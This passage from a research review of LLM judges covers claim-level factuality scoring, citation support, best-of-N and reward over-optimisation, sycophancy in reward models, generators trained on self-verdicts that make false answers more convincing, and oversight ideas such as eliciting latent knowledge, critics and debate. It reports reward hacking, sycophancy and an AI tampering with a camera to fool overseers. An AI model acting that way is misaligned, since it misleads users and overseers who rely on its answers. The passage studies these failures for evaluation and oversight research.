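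| Long, with the misconception | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The answer that contains the misconception scores much higher when K is 10, but the short true answer scores higher when K is 2. Both measures count the false claim as one tenth of the long answer, although it is the only claim the user asked about. An evaluator who cares about misconceptions needs to give the central claim more weight or report it separately.

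FACTS Grounding uses the opposite rule, failing the whole response for one unsupported claim. If a program applied that rule to separate verdicts on each claim, the judge's errors would cause longer answers to fail more often. A judge that wrongly rejected 3% of true claims, independently of one another, would pass an answer with 20 true claims only 54% of the time.

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide a false premise that the answer accepts, because the list of claims won't include the premise unless the model that splits the answer makes it explicit.

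### A citation that exists and a citation that supports the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE's search service returns short snippets of each page, which may omit the table or footnote that settles a claim. SAFE can then reject a true claim for lack of support, or accept a false one because a fragment seems to confirm it.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generates follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. Except on programming questions, the judge, GPT-5-mini, searches for the cited work and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It can run up to five searches, checking after each one whether it has enough evidence. A program then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total, and the judge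 checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper to support the claim that the benchmark covers knowledge that changes over time. The paper exists, but SimpleQA requires questions whose answers don't change. The table shows how often claims about research papers failed each test.

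| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the invented references but left many claims that their sources don't support. A checker that only confirmed that each citation exists would have found a problem with 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims, although more than half had one. Both models now have successors, so the rates are out of date, but the difference between checking that a source exists and checking that it supports the claim is the more durable result.

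Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with their joint labels on whether a source supports a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge's lead over the OpenAI model is about four claims, too few to establish that the judge is better. The percentages also don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

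Fan and colleagues deliberately measure whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. They therefore count a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, but not a false claim that accurately reports a mistaken source.

### When the retrieved pages repeat the misconception

That last case is the main danger of giving a judge a search tool. If a generator cites a web page that repeats the misconception about gum, a judge that checks only whether the page supports the claim will accept it.

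The search itself can make this more likely. A query built from the claim, such as "swallowed gum stays in the body for years", favours pages that contain those words. Feng and colleagues avoid this by searching from the question alone, so that a false answer can't influence which pages the judge sees. Snippets can also mislead, because one from a page that corrects the claim may break off after "Many people believe that swallowed gum stays in the body for years". Reading the full page, as HalluHard's judge does, helps with this.

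A judge may also count the same evidence several times. Suppose a page is four times as likely to support a claim if the claim is true than if it is false, and the claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Three independent pages that support the claim multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, to 16 to 1, or 94%. If two of the pages copied the third, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds become 1 to 1, or 50%. Popular misconceptions spread by copying, so a judge that counts pages will be most overconfident about them.

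None of the experiments in this section planted a misconception in the pages that a judge retrieved, so they give only indirect evidence of how one would affect verdicts. The closest evidence comes from the swapped references. GPT-4o often rejected an answer that matched a false reference, and the same tendency could protect a judge from a false web page when its own knowledge is correct. GPT-5 nearly always graded by the reference, which is right when an evaluator supplies an answer key, but a judge that treated search results the same way would repeat their mistakes. Much may depend on the prompt, because an instruction to weigh the evidence, unlike one to grade by a reference, allows the judge to doubt a source.

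Generators are vulnerable to bad source material. Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered 32% and 45% of questions correctly with no documents. Both fell to 20% when given irrelevant documents. A page that states a misconception could have a larger effect than an irrelevant one, because it answers the question directly.

Each available precaution has a drawback. An evaluator can restrict the search to sources with good editorial standards, as Feng and colleagues did with Wikipedia. This should work for misconceptions as well known as the one about gum, but a general encyclopedia may not cover a recent change in one country's regulations. An evaluator can also reject any claim on which sources disagree, much as the people who checked the answer keys for FACTS marked an answer inaccurate if they found evidence both for and against it. A judge following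 this rule would reject the gum misconception whenever the search returned a correction, but it would also reject the true answer whenever the search returned a page that repeats the myth.

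## What happens when answers are selected or trained on a judge's score

A judge's mistakes matter more when its scores are used to select answers or train a generator. A judge that wrongly accepts 2% of a generator's answers shifts a benchmark result by about two percentage points, but those answers can make up most of the output in best-of-N selection, which keeps only the highest-scoring of N answers.

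### An AUC of 0.95 and a false answer most of the time

Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are true, 38% are ordinary errors that the judge always scores below the true answers, and 2% are misconceptions that it scores above everything else. A true answer outscores 38 of every 40 false ones, so the judge's AUC is 0.95. Best-of-N selection shows the user an ordinary error only if all N answers are ordinary errors, but it shows a misconception if even one of the N is a misconception. Therefore

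P(chosen answer is false) = 0.38^N + (1 − 0.98^N)

The last column of the table uses scores from the gum example: 0.80 for a true answer, 0.30 for an ordinary error and 0.85 for a misconception.

| Answers sampled (N) | Chosen answer is an ordinary error | Chosen answer is a misconception | Chosen answer is false | Average score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 2% | 40% | 0.61 |
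| 4 | 2% | 8% | 10% | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0% | 28% | 28% | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0% | 73% | 73% | 0.84 |

Sampling four answers instead of one removes most of the errors. Beyond four, extra samples increase errors, and from N = 26 the user would be better off with a single answer picked at random. The judge's average score rises throughout the table, so someone who monitored only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

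The AUC does not reveal this problem because it compares randomly drawn pairs, whereas selection depends on the very top of the ranking. With 64 samples, the chosen answer comes from the top 5% of the judge's scores 96% of the time. A judge with a much lower AUC can therefore be better at selecting answers. Suppose another judge scores a fifth of the true answers below every false one and the rest above every false one. Its AUC is only 0.80, but its chosen answer is false 7% of the time with 4 samples and almost never with 16.

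The example assumes that every question carries the same 2% risk, but misconceptions cluster on particular questions. If the generator instead states a misconception 40% of the time on 5% of questions and never on the rest, the overall share of misconceptions is still 2% and the AUC is still 0.95. About 5% of the chosen answers are then false at both N = 16 and N = 64, much less than when the risk is uniform. But those false answers all fall on the same 5% of questions, where users get the misconception over 99.9% of the time, compared with 40% without selection.

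### From selection to training

Training changes the generator itself instead of choosing among its answers, but the pressure is similar. Many methods reward high scores and penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result of that trade-off gives each answer a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β means harder optimisation. With the same three kinds of answer and the same scores, β = 0.1 leaves 5% misconceptions and hardly any ordinary errors, a large improvement on the original 40% of false answers. At β = 0.02 misconceptions make up 29% of the output, and at β = 0.01 they make up 83%. A lead of only 0.05 in the judge's score is enough to produce this result.

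Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic account of this pattern in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised answers harder against a small reward model, its scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. They called this over-optimisation. Their result suggests checking the chosen answers against labels made independently of the judge, and ending training, or holding N fixed, once accuracy on those labels stops improving. In the worked case, that would mean stopping at four samples.

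### Misconceptions and the Claude 2 preference model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested answer selection on 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest came from GPT-4. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The judge was a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 and had trained partly on human choices between answers.

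The judge compared a sycophantic response, which agreed with the user, with two truthful ones. A person wrote the first, which briefly corrected the user without explanation. A language model wrote the second, which was more helpful and also explained why the user was wrong. The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

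The judge ranked the sycophantic response above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually ranked the helpful correction above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it ranked the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time. The hardest misconceptions were those that Claude 2, a model related to the judge, rated most likely to be true.

People showed a similar pattern. Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each sycophantic response with the helpful correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, so more of these comparisons would not have fixed the reward model.

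The researchers then instructed a model to agree with the user, sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception, and had a judge pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful response would still have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 responses was truthful. So on roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic response even though a truthful one was available.

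Selecting with the reward model still reduced sycophancy on average across all 266 misconceptions, though by less than selecting with a better judge would have. The same reward model did better when the researchers put a user's request for truthful answers before the conversation, so it could evidently detect some of the false claims but was not penalising them enough. The models are from 2023, and Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept that needs more thorough fact-checking. The results also depend on Claude 2's judgement of whether each selected response refuted the misconception, and it may have made mistakes on the same false claims that it accepted as true.

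### How much of the sycophancy comes from the reward

Many researchers concluded from such findings that training on preferences causes sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One of its three benchmarks uses mathematical and medical questions to measure how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user pushes back. The table gives that rate after each stage, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses.

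| Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate for two models and raised it slightly for the third. The other two benchmarks measure agreement with a user's opinions and flattery in personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it showed after preference training.

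This is good evidence that a better reward model would not be enough to remove sycophancy from models like these, but it doesn't rule out the reward as a partial cause. Stronger models wrote much of the fine-tuning text, and they had gone through preference training themselves, so some of the sycophancy may have come from the rewards used to train them. The preferred responses in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy for all three models.

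Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined human choices between responses, separating cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it wasn't. In two older datasets, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In a newer dataset with annotators from five countries, the difference was 1.5 points. The datasets differed most on claims that deserved a correction. When a user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators in the newer dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

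The same researchers also showed how a judge's instructions can reward agreement without mentioning it. They picked 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Some of the rubrics rewarded deference, including the one for social harmony, which favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each rubric, they then trained Llama 3.2 3B twice, once with a judge that followed the rubric and once with a judge that followed its opposite.

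After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites. The rubric-trained model had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the average gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The researchers' own grader, a prompted language model, judged the responses. It had matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 responses.

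### A model trained on its own verdicts

These studies changed how agreeable the answers were. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens to plain correctness when a model trains on verdicts that it gives itself. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

1. The model answers each of 128 training questions four times.
2. The same model judges each answer without seeing the answer key.
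3. Training raises the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected answers to the same question. The method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
4. After two rounds, the model answers 1,319 new questions. The judge scores these answers too, and a program compares them with an answer key that neither the judge nor the training ever used.

The hidden key makes it possible to tell a real improvement from a rise in the judge's scores alone.

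| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the judge passes | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Share that match the hidden key | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Gap | 0.51 | 0.74 |

After training, the judge marked 94% of the answers as correct, but only 20% were, averaged over three runs. In a longer version with five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

The gap depends on the judge's two kinds of error. The judge passes false answers that it should reject, which widens the gap, and rejects true answers that it should pass, which narrows it:

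gap = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

Before training, 79.1% of the answers were false. The judge accepted 65.1% of the false answers and rejected 3.6% of the true ones, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the answers' accuracy was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51. Training did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of false answers the judge accepted to about 90%.

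Since the judge can't accept more than all of the false answers, the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou presents this as a testable bound, but it can hardly fail, because no pass rate can be higher than 1. It is still useful as a measure of how much room there is for inflation. What had to be found by experiment was how much of that room the training would fill:

| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
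|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

A control experiment linked the inflation to the judge. Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm, but rewarded answers that matched the correct solution. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap changed by less than 0.01, so the training method itself didn't make answers more convincing.

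Even the perfect reward in that control raised the generator's accuracy by only three percentage points. Zhou had told the generator to return only a short structured answer, with its usual reasoning turned off, so a model that could solve 93% of these problems got 21% right. Because it could barely become more accurate, it could raise its score only by making wrong answers look better. A generator with more room to improve its accuracy might not learn to do this.

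### Other judges and the same false answers

The model may have learned the quirks of a single judge, in which case other judges would catch its errors. To test this, Zhou had several other models judge the answers from before and after training, without retraining anything. The table gives the share of false answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
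| Qwen3-4B, the generator itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more false answers after training, including the judges from other companies. After training, 255 false answers were newly accepted by all three judges in the panel. For 117 of them, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer to the same question. Llama's acceptance rate rose much less than the other judges' rates, so the effect transferred only partially. These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the false answers after training.

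Rewarding an answer only if all three judges on the panel accepted it did not help. The panel's acceptance of the generator's false answers rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. An error that all three judges accept is also more likely to be accepted by a fourth. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in this training, went from accepting 56% of the false answers to accepting 85%.

The result is less certain for other generators. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both generator and judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

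Selection produced a similar gap without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them itself, and hidden tests checked whether the programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 0.20 higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 0.59, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, reduced the gap to 0.38 on the same programs.

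The wording of the judge's prompt had a large effect here. With a strict prompt, Llama 3.1 8B passed fewer of the selected programs than actually worked, a gap of −0.11. With a lenient prompt, it passed far more than worked, a gap of +0.72. A strict prompt alone doesn't solve the problem, because the judge also rejected about 90% of the correct programs when given one in a related test.

### Committing to an answer first

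When told to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject an answer if uncertain, the judge, Qwen3-4B, still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's false answers, measured on 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, which it could still see, and to accept only if the two matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%.

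The likeliest explanation is that the proposed answer had been influencing the judge's own working. Zhou gives a way to test for this. If a judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a false answer only by making the same mistake, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where its accuracy counts only the questions that the generator got wrong. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 0.93, so an independent judge could have accepted at most 7% of the false answers. At 71.9%, the judge that had orders to solve the problem first can't have been working independently.

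Hiding the generator's answer until the judge has finished gives the same protection. On the full test set, a judge used this way accepted about 1% of false answers and 97% of true ones. When Zhou used its verdicts as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 false answers across three runs, and the inflation never appeared. But accuracy didn't improve, for the same reason that it had barely risen with the exact-match reward.

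Part of the benefit may come from letting the judge write more. In the repeat with a Gemma generator, the judge that solved problems first could write 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write 256, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of solving the problem independently from the effect of extra computation. A judge that needs more computation to be reliable is still worth having.

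The remedy also requires a judge that can do the task. On the coding problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced Qwen3-8B's gap at 16 samples from 0.38 to 0.23, but it made Qwen3-1.7B's gap slightly worse because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. The remedy also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers. With free-text answers, a person or another language model has to decide whether "it passes through" and "it leaves the body within a few days" are the same claim.

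### When the judge would give the same false answer

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works on arithmetic because wrong answers there are scattered, so a judge that miscalculates is unlikely to get the same wrong number as the generator. In Zhou's figures, the judge got about 7% of the problems wrong but accepted only about 1% of the false answers, which suggests that its mistake matched the generator's in roughly one case in six.

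When the judge and the generator have learned the same misconception, their answers will almost certainly match. A judge that has learned that swallowed gum stays in the body for years will give that as its own answer, so it will accept the same answer from the generator and reject the true one. In best-of-N selection, this judge would choose the misconception whenever at least one sample contained it. The inequality still holds, but it permits a false acceptance rate of up to 80% if the judge is right on only 20% of such questions.

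Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that giving judges their own answers as references didn't help on questions they had answered incorrectly. Zhou also acknowledges that the method assumes the judge's errors are largely independent of the generator's.

In a middle case, the judge could give the correct answer itself but goes along with a fluent wrong answer or a user's stated belief. Having the judge commit to its own answer first could help a great deal with those errors, because it would retrieve the fact before reading the case against it. Sharma and colleagues got better results by adding a request for truthful answers, which suggests that such cases exist. These studies did not test committing first on misconceptions, so we don't know how many it would catch.

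Training produced no inflation on TruthfulQA in Zhou's experiment, but this is weak reassurance because Qwen3-4B was already truthful on 89% of the questions, so the gap could not have exceeded 0.11. Zhou doesn't report how many of the remaining false answers the judge accepted after training. If it accepted most of them and also rejected some true answers, the two errors would partly cancel and the gap would still be small. A better test would use questions on which the generator often states a misconception and would report the judge's false acceptance rate for those answers separately.

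The evidence for the main result is also limited. It comes from a single-author preprint, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest gaps appeared only when reasoning was suppressed. Frontier models answer school arithmetic almost perfectly, but the conditions that produced the gap could still arise on problems at the edge of their ability, where accuracy is low and a wrong answer can look as good as a right one.

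### Training that made answers more factual

Training on factuality scores can also work. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a critic called FENCE, which checks claims against documents from a web search, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. They then used it to prepare training data for a generator that writes short biographies:

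1. The generator writes several biographies of the same person, and another model splits each into claims.
2. FENCE checks every claim against the documents and explains what is wrong with the false ones.
3. For each false claim, the generator has to say, without any documents, whether the claim is true, false or unknown to it. If it replies "unknown", it deletes the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation.
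4. FENCE scores the original and revised biographies by the share of claims that are true. The generator first learns to imitate the best ones and then, through DPO, to prefer them to lower-scoring ones.

The deletion rule is based on earlier findings that training a model to state facts it barely knows can make it invent more. For example, FENCE detected an incorrect birthday in a biography of an American football executive. The correct date counted as a fact the generator barely knew, so the revision removed the birthday instead of correcting it.

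The researchers tested the trained generators on 100 people who were not in the training data:

| Generator | True claims per response | False claims per response | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 17.8 | 17.2 | 51.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 20.4 | 10.8 | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, before | 10.7 | 17.0 | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, after | 10.8 | 8.7 | 55.4% |

The counts matter because a generator can raise its share of true claims just by saying less. The trained Llama 3 made 11% fewer claims and the trained Llama 2 made 29% fewer, but the whole reduction came from false claims, while the number of true ones stayed the same or rose. Llama 3 also wrote less about obscure people, and refused more often to write about them, but wrote more about famous ones.

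Xie and colleagues measured the gain themselves, using the same three search tools as in training. If those tools regularly returned a page with a false claim, the training could have taught the claim and the test would have counted it as true. A second test, on TruthfulQA, is more independent because it used a classifier built for that benchmark. The share of Llama 3's answers rated both truthful and informative rose from 58.9% to 67.1%. Answers that decline to comment don't count as informative, so more frequent refusals can't explain the rise. However, the training included 114 other TruthfulQA questions from the same categories, which makes it less surprising that the gain carried over. Both generators are now several generations old.

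The critic's quality accounted for some of the improvement. In a simpler recipe that only ranked the generator's own unedited biographies, replacing an untrained Llama 3 judge with FENCE raised the share of true claims from 58.5% to 60.9%. Revising the biographies and deleting information outside the generator's knowledge raised the share to 65.4%. Each additional round of revision made the training biographies more accurate, but the trained generator's results stopped improving after the third round.

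FENCE differs from Zhou's self-judge in two ways that probably both matter. Its verdicts depended on documents that the generator had not written, so a false claim could not get a high score by being well phrased. The generator could also legitimately raise its score by leaving out uncertain claims, an option that Zhou's arithmetic model didn't have.

More recent reinforcement learning has given the judge an answer key. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* trained a Qwen3 reasoning model on 10,000 mathematics problems and 10,000 factual questions, with a judge that compared each factual answer with the known one. A standard method raised the model's accuracy on SimpleQA from 18.9% to 23.6%. A modified method, which started some of the training responses with the first few words of a direct answer, raised it to 28.3%, about twice the gain. On AA-Omniscience the gains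 were smaller, from 16.1% to 16.7% with the standard method and to 18.6% with the modified one.

Under the modified method, responses became much shorter in about the first 40 training steps, as the model stopped reasoning at length about simple facts. The average length then rose again, but the shortest responses stayed short. The researchers attribute this to the model spending more words on hard questions and answering easy ones directly. They took the measurements themselves, but they used public benchmarks with answer keys, so a judge's beliefs are less likely to have inflated the result.

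However, the training penalized a false answer no more than an admission that the model didn't know. Training of this kind can raise accuracy by encouraging guesses, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the model also made more false claims. FENCE's deletion rule instead encourages the model to say less. A full evaluation would therefore report correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

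Neither study measured whether the answers became vaguer. The claim counts for FENCE make it unlikely that the generators just said less, but "born in the 1950s" counts the same as "born on January 17, 1953". A generator trained on such counts could learn to write the vaguer version, which is less likely to be wrong. An evaluator could detect this by checking whether the answers still contain the dates, names and quantities a reader would want.

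## Judges and critics in the oversight of more capable models

The training runs that made answers more factual used retrieved documents or an answer key. Some questions people ask the strongest models have neither, because nobody yet knows the answer. An overseer (the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer) can't test a judge on those questions, so the overseer tests it on questions with known answers and relies on it for the rest.

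### Error rates that have to carry over

Estimating the share of true answers from a judge's overall acceptance rate assumes that the judge accepts true and false answers at about the same rates when the questions change. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones in testing, then accepts 74% of answers to a new set of hard questions. If its error rates carry over, the usual correction gives a true share of (0.74 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90 = 77%. But the judge would also accept 74% if only 40% of the answers were true and it accepted 95% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Without labels for the hard questions, the overall acceptance rate can't separate the two cases.

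There are good reasons to expect the rates to change. The judge often can't answer hard questions either, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a reference answer graded responses to such questions much less reliably. The judge may also share the generator's mistakes. If the generator has trained on the judge's verdicts, as in Zhou's experiment, the judge will accept a larger share of its remaining false answers. However, the 15 judges in *Variation in Verification* rejected false answers at rates that did not vary systematically with difficulty, although every problem had a known answer.

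Researchers can test the assumption indirectly through sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Overseers who lack some knowledge judge a model's answers, and researchers compare the overseers' verdicts with expert verdicts or an answer key. Most of the experiments below have this form. They measure how well oversight works when the overseer doesn't have the answer, but only on questions that somebody else could answer.

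### A judge that reports what people would believe

Even if a model answers every checkable question correctly, we can't tell from that what it has learned to report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show, and the system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict the video.

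The natural remedy is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. People can label only the simple cases, where they are sure what happened, so the reporter learns from those and then has to answer in cases where people can't tell. Two different reporters would match the labels equally well:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it in human terms.
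- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree in every case that people understand. When a plan successfully tampers with the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Their training loss is identical, so the labels don't determine which one training produces. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces them.

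Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that would work in every case they could think of, so their counterexample shows that training on easy questions isn't guaranteed to work, not that it usually fails. They find it plausible that a reporter would learn direct translation, since the predictor already models the situation.

Simple fixes have counterexamples too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator's answers depend only on what a person can see. But a reporter could get this reward without being any more honest, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any possible world that fits the video and then answering as if that world were real.

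Shared misconceptions let researchers test a small version of this problem. Suppose a person labels 1,000 answers and gets 20 wrong, all because she believes common misconceptions such as the one about gum. A judge that reports the truth disagrees with 20 labels, while one that predicts her beliefs disagrees with none, so training on her labels favours the second. Random slips would not have this effect, because a model can't learn to predict them.

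The test would check whether a judge had learned to report the truth or to predict its labellers. Researchers would take a model that can already correct many misconceptions, train it on labels from people who believe some of them, then ask it about others that the same people would also believe. If the judge had learned to predict the labellers, it would accept these new misconceptions instead of rejecting them. The researchers could detect this because they know the right answers.

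The Claude 2 reward model did better on misconceptions when the prompt asked for truthful answers, which hints at what such a test might find. The parallel with the vault in Christiano and colleagues' "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is incomplete, because a labeller who is wrong about gum can look it up, whereas the people watching the vault's video cannot see what the camera misses. The report also leaves most of its discussion of labelling mistakes to an appendix.

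### Critiques that help people find flaws

A critic could improve the labels by showing people errors they would have missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. People then looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people working honestly, and by people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some reviewers worked alone, and others saw eight critiques by the model.

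The people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The share of model-written summaries in which people found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A persuasive critic could produce the same changes by getting people to accept false complaints, so the writers of the misleading summaries checked whether people had found the planted flaw. People found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of all complaints to be valid, 71% with critiques and 73% without. The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws, though people still missed more than half of the planted ones.

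Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers. The first used the model's estimate of the probability that each answer was flawed. The second used the model's critique of each answer, after a person had decided whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

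Models were better at picking the better summary than at writing critiques that pointed out flaws, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The same gap appeared for a logic puzzle, but critiques worked better for addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap does not necessarily mean that the models knew of flaws they left out. A model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, which would help it pick the better summary without giving it a flaw to point out. For factual answers, the concerning case would be a judge that gives a misconception a low score but doesn't mention it in the critique, because a person who saw only the critique would miss the warning in the score.

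*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a harder and more realistic task, finding bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, on people's ratings of critiques. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who took a median of about 50 minutes per example. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

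The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or edit its comments produced critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented bugs.

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second reviewer read the claim and confirmed a substantial problem 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's help, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and reviewers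 may have confirmed some claims because they were persuasive rather than correct. The researchers warn that critics may remove some human biases from the labels but add new, consistent ones.

### Debate and the single adviser

Someone who can't tell a real flaw from an invented one might do better if another model answered the critic. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

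*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both debate and a single adviser, using questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or not. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

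| Help given to the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap. Selecting arguments for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, but the side with the correct answer gains more, presumably because the story contains better quotations for it. A single adviser becomes more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, and the judge has no opposing argument for comparison.

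The benefit of debate depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and that a model's own knowledge may be hard to cite or verify. An unsourced debate about gum would be closer to that case than to the debates they tested.

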